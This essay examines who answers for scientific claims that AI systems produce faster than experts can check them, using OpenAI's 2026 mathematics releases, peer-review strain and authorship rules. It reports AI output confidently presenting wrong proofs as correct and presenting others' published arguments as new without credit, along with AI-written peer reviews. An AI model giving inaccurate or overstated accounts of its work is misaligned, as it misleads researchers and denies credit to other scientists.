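# Who is responsible for judging scientific claims when AI produces them faster than people can check them

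## What judging a scientific claim involves, and what it means to be responsible for it

A scientific claim becomes common knowledge when people competent to judge it have done so and others trust their judgment. This worked fairly well while it took experts longer to produce a proof or an experiment than to judge one. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to write proofs, analyses and whole papers faster than experts could evaluate them, and it became unclear who has to judge these claims and who is responsible for a claim that nobody has judged.

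On October 26, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Proving that the theory "exists" means showing that it holds together as mathematics, exactly and without simplifying approximations. This is one part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a prize of a million dollars. The model's written proof ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, said the company had waited for a computer-checkable version before going public because the work was so long and complex. A committee of five outside physicists then examined the material. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*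 reports that on November 10 the five declared themselves satisfied, although they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

A physicist who hears this news has to decide whether to believe the theorem. Nobody can hold the model responsible for the claim. The company waited for a computer check, and the five experts vouch for a result whose written proof they have not fully understood. If someone finds a mistake in five years, it is not obvious who will be responsible for it.

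### The four parts of evaluation

Evaluating a scientific claim means asking whether it is correct, whether it is new and gives due credit, whether it matters, and whether anyone understands it. A claim can pass any of these tests and fail another. Verification checks only correctness, but it is easy to mistake for the whole evaluation because an incorrect claim usually has little other value.

A scientific claim can be correct without being new. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard archive of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had found other people's published solutions, which may well have been right.

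The opposite failure occurred in First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that eleven mathematicians assembled in early 2026, keeping the solutions off the internet so that no model could look them up. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that in the organisers' own trials, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, of which two held up under expert review. OpenAI also entered the challenge, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without experts.

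A proof can be correct and new and still fail to credit earlier work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's first submission passed the five physicists' tests but did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. It is harder to judge how much of the proof is new. Mint traces its techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

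A result's significance depends on what it changes. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would alter how physicists work, since they already trust the theory because of its predictions. He thought a solution to the mass gap, the other half of the problem, would have more effect. A harsher critic, in the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, found few of the new ideas that the subject needs. Experts can disagree about significance without anyone having made a mathematical error. A result can also be correct, new and easy to understand but too insignificant to publish, such as the product of two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

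Finally, understanding means that a person can follow why the result holds, explain it to others and use the idea elsewhere. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes about a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The theorem may be true, but after trying to read the paper, the colleague said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

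### Checking beforehand and answering afterwards

Epistemic responsibility is the duty to have adequate grounds for what one asserts or endorses, and to answer for it when challenged. A reviewer who recommends a paper, or a committee that declares itself satisfied with a claim, shares this responsibility with the authors.

Under the definition, a responsible person must check a claim before making it and can be called to account for it later. Lloyd (2025), in *Epistemic Responsibility*, asks for both from a named person. Under the standard he proposes for papers with AI-generated content, a human checker must confirm that the references are accurate, that the sources support the claims, and that the text does not copy or closely paraphrase other texts. The paper must name that person at the top and give contact details in case questions arise. Lloyd presents these checks as a minimum. A paper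 could pass them all and still contain a bad argument.

Checking a claim and answering for it are separate responsibilities. A mathematician who studies a proof for a month and misses a subtle error has checked it as carefully as anyone could ask. When a reader finds the error, she still has to admit it and correct or withdraw her endorsement. A colleague who endorses the same kind of proof without reading it has failed in his duty, even if the proof is correct and nobody finds out.

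For the Yang–Mills committee, taking care before releasing a claim conflicted with answering for it afterwards. Its members at first withheld the proof materials because, as Douglas and colleagues explained, they thought it their responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already announced the result, and *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the delay left a public claim standing for a month while people who knew the subject had no means of challenging it. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it knew of and declared that the release was not an endorsement. A committee that posts a proof as unassessed needs grounds only for the accuracy of that label, not for the proof's correctness, and a reader who believes the proof anyway is responsible for doing so.

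### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an outcome only if he had control over it and knew what he was doing. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives based on those facts. In one of his examples, a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead, because a user cannot expect or control an explosion.

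Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines an elevator whose software keeps adapting to passenger traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. No operator gave the command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait because the software had changed its own settings since delivery. A responsibility gap is a situation like this, where harm or error occurs and nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible.

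An expert cannot always check every output. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. He points out in a footnote that if an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He adds that human supervision also fails when a machine works too fast, or with too many variables, for a person to control it in real time.

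Matthias's argument concerns machines whose behaviour changes as they run, but his two conditions also apply to piles of manuscripts. Suppose a specialist can properly check two manuscripts a week. That is her evaluation capacity, the number of claims a competent evaluator can properly assess in a given time. If two manuscripts arrive in a week, she can learn what is in each and accept or reject it on its merits. If forty arrive, she can accept the thirty-eight she has no time to check, refuse them or pick among them by title, but none of these choices would be based on what a particular manuscript contains. Without that knowledge, she also lacks control in Matthias's sense. At two a week, she would need nearly seven years to check OpenAI's October release alone.

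The parallel is limited because a manuscript can wait, whereas an elevator has to carry passengers while it learns, and Matthias thinks society cannot do without such systems. Nobody has to post, cite or believe a manuscript right away, so someone controlled the decision to put it forward, even if no one knew enough to vouch for it. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility when he remarks that a manufacturer who fails to advertise an elevator's dangers might still be responsible for selling it, whatever one concludes about the particular breakdown. Similarly, the number of manuscripts may excuse an evaluator who misses a given error without excusing the people who produced so many.

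### Relying on what others know

Much of ordinary science would fail a strict reading of the knowledge condition, because scientists constantly endorse results they have not checked and could not check. Hardwig (1985) built a theory from this observation in *Epistemic Dependence*. Suppose A, an expert, has good evidence for a proposition and B, a layman, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make B's belief in the proposition rational, even if B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and might not understand it.

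B has evidence that A has conducted the necessary inquiry and knows what he is talking about. This is an odd kind of reason to believe the proposition, because the case for it is no stronger after B learns that A has the evidence. B therefore relies partly on trust in A where B would otherwise need evidence for the proposition itself. Hardwig's main argument for accepting this is that the alternative is absurd. People in any complex culture collectively know far more than one person could check, so if rational belief required one's own evidence, a culture would become less rational the more it knew.

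Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Five groups in different regions then analysed the pictures, measuring 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists who could not make the theoretical revisions the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig sees two ways to describe what such a team achieves. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

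This dependence on others for knowledge whose grounds one cannot check is called epistemic dependence. A layman who cannot fault an expert's argument can still ask whether the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks these questions count for more when they come from a layman than from a fellow expert, because experts can test the argument itself. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, draws on a common philosophical distinction between trust and reliance, in which a person we trust can betray us but a tool we merely rely on can only disappoint us. The trust that science needs is trust in agents who can take responsibility for what they do, so Koskinen doubts that it can extend to AI systems.

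Hardwig's theory also holds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the charm experiment the evidence was spread over many people, but for each piece of it, someone had done the work. For a 1,147-page proof that a model wrote and its examiners do not fully understand, it is hard to say who is at the end of the chain.

### Peer review and formal proof

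Science has long relied on peer review to judge claims. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous and unpaid, who report on whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the work is new and whether it deserves publication. The editor then decides. Reviewers seldom redo the work, and Hardwig observes that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious. Peer review reduces the need to trust authors, but it still requires some trust because, as Koskinen points out, readers must rely on the honesty and thoroughness of reviewers whose names they do not know.

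A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, precise enough for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem as stated in the code follows from the axioms and definitions, and few human referees could offer as much assurance on that point. People still have to judge statement fidelity, which is whether the formal proof proves what is claimed in the accompanying human-readable paper. Most of the Yang–Mills committee's early work was judging this. In their statement of November 3, Douglas and colleagues described checking that the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They later reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity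 Stunt* maintains that the result is still of a weak kind that the official problem statement expressly excludes. Running the checker again could not settle that objection, because it concerns whether the theorem meets the official problem's requirements.

Disputes over cases like this one involve four answers to the question of who is responsible. Some hold that whoever presents a claim must answer for it, however it was produced. Others hold the releaser responsible, meaning the company or group that runs the AI system and makes its scientific output public. A third view gives the job to the scientific community, with its journals, committees and habits of criticism. A fourth would leave the checking to machines, provided that a person or institution answers for what the machines have checked.

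## How far AI output has outrun checking

When scientific claims arrive faster than competent people can check them, the backlog grows by the difference. If the specialists in one field can properly evaluate ten manuscripts a month and fourteen arrive, four remain unchecked after the first month and forty-eight after a year. If the specialists take manuscripts in order of arrival, a new one then waits almost five months. The wait keeps growing until specialists check more, authors submit less, or the field stops trying to check every manuscript.

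A single large release could add years of work to the backlog. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026 into 372 groups of related results. If an expert needed forty hours to evaluate each group, the whole release would take 14,880 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. At ten hours a group it would take about two years, and at two hundred hours about forty. Nobody seems to have measured how long the work takes, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that many of the papers run to over 100 pages, so ten hours a group looks optimistic.

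An expert on fluid equations usually cannot judge a proof in number theory, and perhaps only a handful of people would notice that a given manuscript repeats a known argument. The capacity to check proofs therefore differs from field to field, and a field with three qualified readers can fall years behind while experts in neighbouring fields have time to spare. If any mathematician could check any proof, the eight person-years needed to check the whole release would be a small burden. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed an open letter about the AI companies' methods that autumn, and two hours from each would be enough.

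### Ten results in August

OpenAI's mathematical releases grew quickly during 2026. In May the company published one result, a disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that other mathematicians had written in response by August.

The same document announced ten new results, in fields from sphere packing to quantum computing. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote a formal proof of each result in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens, the units of text by which it bills users, would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), who blogged about the announcement on August 1, read this as a limit of $2,000 per result.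 He added that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Either way, the proofs were cheap, although the figure leaves out the time of the people who prepared the manuscripts.

Ten results in nearly 250 pages were few enough for specialists to read closely, and they raised objections within days. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. Miller said this pointed to research misconduct.

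The other result concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's paper establishes that at least one group is not. The news stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read the paper as he would have read a human's. He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

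None of the critics in the article disputed that the theorems were correct. They complained about credit, which a Lean proof cannot settle, and about OpenAI's announcement, which at first claimed that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI changed that wording, told the magazine that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, and promised small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had done their best with the citations and blamed its publicity department for the rest.

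The old habits of criticism therefore worked quickly for ten results. They depended on people who knew the literature of a small field, such as Miller, who had written part of it. When several hundred manuscripts appear on one day, it is harder to count on the right person happening to read the right one.

### Navier–Stokes in September

On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had proved that in three dimensions the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point where some quantity, such as the fluid's speed,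 grows without limit.

OpenAI had begun the effort a week earlier, on September 1. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by the company's figures, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify, less than four and a half days in total.

*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof seven weeks later. They knew it was worth the effort because a Lean proof had come with it, although a team led from Cambridge had found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Comparing the model's 105 hours with those seven weeks gives only a rough sense of the gap, because nobody counted the hours that mathematicians spent reading, and most of them presumably had other work to do.

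The dispute over credit was also more serious than the one in August. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. The company denied it (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Miller could prove his case in August by pointing to a published paper. An allegation about unpublished work is harder to evaluate because it depends on who had seen what and when, which the proof itself may not show.

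Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, often described as mathematics' equivalent of a Nobel prize, published the open letter that thousands of their colleagues later signed. They warned that companies which use open problems to test their models could shut down lines of inquiry before anyone had got new techniques or questions from them. OpenAI began consulting an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to release its results, and it released hundreds of them four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

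### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the release of October 6 to the same internal model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) explains that there are fewer discoveries than manuscripts, because one group of manuscripts may contain several proofs of a result, alternative methods or further consequences. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

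Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the repository within four days. They report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of them. OpenAI has not identified the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, though Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that it should. A list of failures would help evaluators and historians, especially if it showed how often a failed attempt had looked like a proof. Readers could then judge how far to trust a manuscript that nobody has read.

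OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this comes to $100 to $1,000 per result. If an expert needs forty hours to check a group, as in the illustration above, each hour of computing for a successful result creates about thirteen hours of expert checking. OpenAI can also run many copies of the model at once.

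The three-hour figure is the company's own average, and some results may have taken far longer. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that OpenAI did not publish the computing time for each problem. OpenAI said that its most famous result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, had not come from the standard procedure. It also told Scientific American that a single prompt to a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until the company released the model and others could repeat the work.

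Accounts also differ on how many results came with a formal proof. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, or about 156 of the 372, and Infobae cites the repository for the same percentage. The Hindustan Times counted 127, or 34%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, so the lower figure may date from the day of release.

Formal proofs reduce the backlog but don't remove it, because people still have to check that each formal statement matches the original problem, along with everything formal verification doesn't cover. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. Suppose a formal proof cuts the expert's work on a group from forty hours to ten. With 156 groups formalised, the illustrative total falls from 14,880 hours to 10,200, or about five and a half person-years.

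### The first errors and the first impressions

On October 7, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen others. It repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified assumptions and updated a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

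It is unclear who found the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found them. A later Infobae article, which relies on Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. If OpenAI is right, it was still checking its results after publishing them. A representative told Retraction Watch that the company had released about half of the results without full verification.

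Within a few days, someone had found and acted on faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The share with faults could be much larger, since few of the manuscripts can have had a careful expert reader by then, or the audit may have caught most of the bad ones. Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics. Sutherland expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, with errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the part of the release without formal proofs. Nobody has yet tested these informed expectations by having specialists referee a random sample of the manuscripts.

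Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on both number theory and Lean, came closest to a count. He looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven that seemed relevant and one with a formal proof. At forty hours each, the thirty would take him about eight months of full-time work and the seven about seven weeks. Selecting the relevant manuscripts therefore saves an expert more time than reading faster would. But Buzzard selected them using his own judgment, and a manuscript he passed over might matter a good deal to someone else. He told New Scientist that the community would need time to accept the results.

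Other mathematicians reported impressions rather than counts. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly forty pages of summaries overwhelming to go through. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought citations to other people's work were better in the ones he had seen. These remarks describe different manuscripts, so they could all be accurate.

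The manuscripts also depend on one another, which makes a backlog harder to clear. The sign error had already shown that one mistake could invalidate three of them. Another manuscript claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, the question of whether a single method could determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The claimed 62-page proof that no such method exists relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee who checks only the 62 pages can establish only that the theorem holds if the other two results do.

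### More results in October and November

OpenAI announced three further results on October 26. The first is a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a question about how little area an infinitely thin needle can sweep out as it turns, and mathematicians had previously proved it in up to three dimensions. The second is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start work on them. The third, the Yang–Mills proof, went to a committee of physicists instead.

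The Yang–Mills material included more than the pure theory, which was the part the committee said it was satisfied with. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* lists separate material on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and on another theory that OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. The blog's author calls the committee's assessments of both highly incomplete. He also objects that the second theory has no Higgs field and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. If he is right, a physicist could reject OpenAI's description of the result without checking the proof.

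Publishing a proof can also create more to read. The committee released the Lean code about two weeks before the 1,147-page manuscript, and *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours other groups had set AI agents to derive explanatory documents from the code. These documents may help readers, but someone has to check them too.

On November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both came with Lean proofs and that Anthropic's had passed three independently written checking programs. Root.cz found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. On November 24 OpenAI released nine more papers, including claims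 about the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices.

OpenAI released 396 results between August 1 and November 24, counting each group from October 6 as one. The average of more than three a day is misleading because 372 of them came out on October 6. The company released thirteen in the next seven weeks. Checking those at forty hours each would take 520 hours, which a small team of the right specialists could manage, although the Yang–Mills manuscript alone would probably take that long. OpenAI has therefore made one very large addition to the backlog, and it is too early to say whether its output in mathematics will exceed evaluation capacity month after month. Other companies are also adding to the backlog.

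### How much of it people have confirmed

There appears to be no public count of how many of the 372 groups independent experts have confirmed. The known corrections are still the three withdrawals and fourteen revisions from October. Infobae again reported three withdrawals on November 29, but its article relied largely on October reporting and may have missed later changes. The other manuscripts may have no known corrections because nobody has read them, so the lack of corrections does not show that they passed review.

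The zeta-function result is among the better supported. The zeros of this function govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves the weaker result that none of them has real part above 7/8. This result has a formal proof, and someone outside the company has repeated the check. Leech and colleagues say that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function in Lean's mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the paper's claim.

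A stronger claim then superseded part of OpenAI's paper. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Claude, and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that researchers have since verified it. If every relevant zero has real part 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI's paper still has some value because it also covers a wider family of functions, which the Riemann hypothesis does not. But anyone who spent October checking only the part about the zeta function would have found by late November that a stronger theorem had made that part unnecessary, so a backlog can shrink without anyone reading the manuscripts in it.

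Other results are in use before anyone has confirmed them. The October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that the proof had spared him several technical complications. According to 72news.ru's summary of the interview, the proof had still not passed a check at the end of November, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If he publishes work that relies on the proof, reviewers of his paper will face the question of whether the proof is correct.

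Machines may clear much of the verification backlog. In September Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had taken 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof draws on thousands of pages of literature. By November 9, according to Quanta Magazine, the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. If every group in the October release had a formal proof, and an expert still had to spend ten hours on each group, the illustrative total would fall to 3,720 hours, or two person-years. That total again rests on an assumption about how many hours a formal proof saves.

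### Where no program can check the claim

Formal proof cannot verify empirical findings. A computer can rerun an analysis if researchers share their data and code, but it cannot establish from a manuscript that they treated patients as described, or that the study's design could answer the question. Reviewers have to judge these matters from a written report. Their workload was already rising before AI systems could write papers. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson et al., 2024) reports that the number of articles in the main scholarly indexes was 47% higher in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists had grown much more slowly.

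AI writing tools have probably added to the growth. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examined about two million preprints and used changes in vocabulary to estimate when each researcher began writing with such tools. After adopting them, researchers posted about a third more papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on the servers for biology and for social science. However, the adoption dates are only estimates, and researchers who adopted the tools may have been about to publish more anyway.

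The same study found that more complex prose tended to go with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI tools, but with a worse chance among papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Editors who once used good writing as a rough guide to which manuscripts deserved attention now have to read further before rejecting one, so each submission may take more of their time even if the number of submissions stays the same.

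Large machine-learning conferences publish unusually full figures on submissions and reviewers, because they review thousands of papers to a single deadline. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, up 38% from 15,671 the year before. It had 20,518 reviewers, so if each submission needs four reviews, the average reviewer has to write about four within a few weeks. These totals don't show how much of the increase is due to AI, since the field has also been attracting more people and money.

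The number of reviewers can also overstate the capacity for checking papers. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Naddaf, 2025) describes an analysis by Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. The company examined 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. It classified about 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, but only about 1% of the submissions. These percentages are estimates from software that makes mistakes, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. If the figure for reviews is roughly right, almost 16,000 of them are poor evidence that a competent person judged the paper. A fifth of the expected checking might not have taken place, even though the conference appeared to have enough reviews.

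### Formulaic papers from public health data

Public health datasets make it easy to produce papers that look empirical without collecting new data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the results. An author can choose one possible cause, such as a nutrient, and one condition, such as depression, run a standard analysis and write up the association. The author can then produce another paper by changing either variable.

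In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 studies of this kind from the previous decade. An average of four appeared each year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by October 9. Many of the papers reduced conditions with many causes to a single factor, and some used only certain years or groups of participants without a clear reason.

Such papers are hard to evaluate one at a time. Suppose researchers test 1,000 associations, none of which is real, and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. About fifty will look significant. If each of the fifty becomes a separate paper, its reviewer sees one significant result and cannot know about the 950 tests that found nothing. Statisticians can correct for this when they know how many tests the researchers ran. Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28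 papers on depression, treating them as one family of tests, and only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant.

The rise in the number of papers is measured, within the limits of a literature search, but AI's part in it is inferred from timing and from how easily software can fill in the template. Authors and companies that sell ready-made papers could follow the same recipe without AI, and some presumably did. A reviewer has to spend time on the manuscript either way. But the study also shows that evaluators can sometimes save time by judging papers in bulk, since one research group found a weakness across 28 papers that 28 separate reviews had apparently failed to stop.

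### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners tested whether a paper written entirely by an AI system could get through peer review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe the system in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). Given a broad topic, it proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the code for its experiments, analysed the data, drew the figures and wrote the manuscript. The team chose three of the finished papers and submitted them to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. The organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

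One of the three papers received reviewer scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's acceptance threshold. It reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways had not worked as hoped. The other two papers scored below the threshold. As agreed beforehand, the team withdrew the one that had passed before it was published.

The scores reflect three reviewers' opinions, but one acceptance out of three papers cannot give a reliable success rate, especially since people had picked the three from a larger set. Workshops also accept a much higher share of submissions than the main conference. When the team read the papers, it found mistakes, including crediting a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook's author instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997. The team concluded that none of the three papers would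 have met the standard of ICLR's main conference.

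## The view that whoever presents a claim answers for it

A researcher who publishes a claim invites other people to rely on it. Most of them will never check it and, as Hardwig observed, trust the author to have the evidence. If she only copied the claim from a model's output, she has no such evidence, and her readers don't know that. Publishing a claim therefore means vouching for it, so she needs grounds for it, whatever tool she used to find it.

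Authors can also check things that nobody else can. Only the person who ran the tests behind a paper knows how many of them found nothing. An author who works with a model knows what she asked it, how many attempts she threw away and which steps looked odd. If she catches an error before publication, she saves every later reader from having to find it.

Readers can question a named author, a journal can retract her paper, and her university can investigate her. This gives her a reason to be careful. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), who work on digital medicine at a German research institute, cite this incentive in *Research with AI Agents* as a reason to keep responsibility with people, since a computer system cannot bear it.

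The duty would also slow the flow of claims to a speed people can manage. A specialist who can check two manuscripts a week can sign about a hundred a year, whether her model writes two hundred or twenty thousand. Journals would still have to review them, so the backlog could grow, but more computing power alone would not add to it. Editors would not need to find out which manuscripts a machine wrote, because authors would have the same duty for all of them.

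### The rules for authors

Mathematicians set out this view in June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration states that responsibility for the correctness of published work that used automated techniques remains "exclusively with the human authors". It grew out of a September 2025 conference attended by about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

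The same clause covers citations. Under it, the people who prepared OpenAI's August paper on sphere packing would have been responsible for finding Stephen Miller's 2016 argument, even if the model never mentioned it. The declaration recommends that authors actively try to trace the sources of a machine's ideas and say in the paper when they cannot. It sets no penalty for ignoring these recommendations.

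Medical journals have more detailed rules. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* says an author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically reviewed the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. An author need not be able to answer every question herself, but she should know which co-author is responsible for which part.

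ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A chatbot may well give a good reply to a reviewer's question, but it has no reputation or job to lose if the reply is false.

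Publishers have kept to this position as AI models have improved. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI when it updated its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says that authors should check the accuracy and validity of their content before submission, however they used AI. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that journals may treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct. In August, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, reaffirmed that authors must be responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit (NISO, *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors*, 2026).

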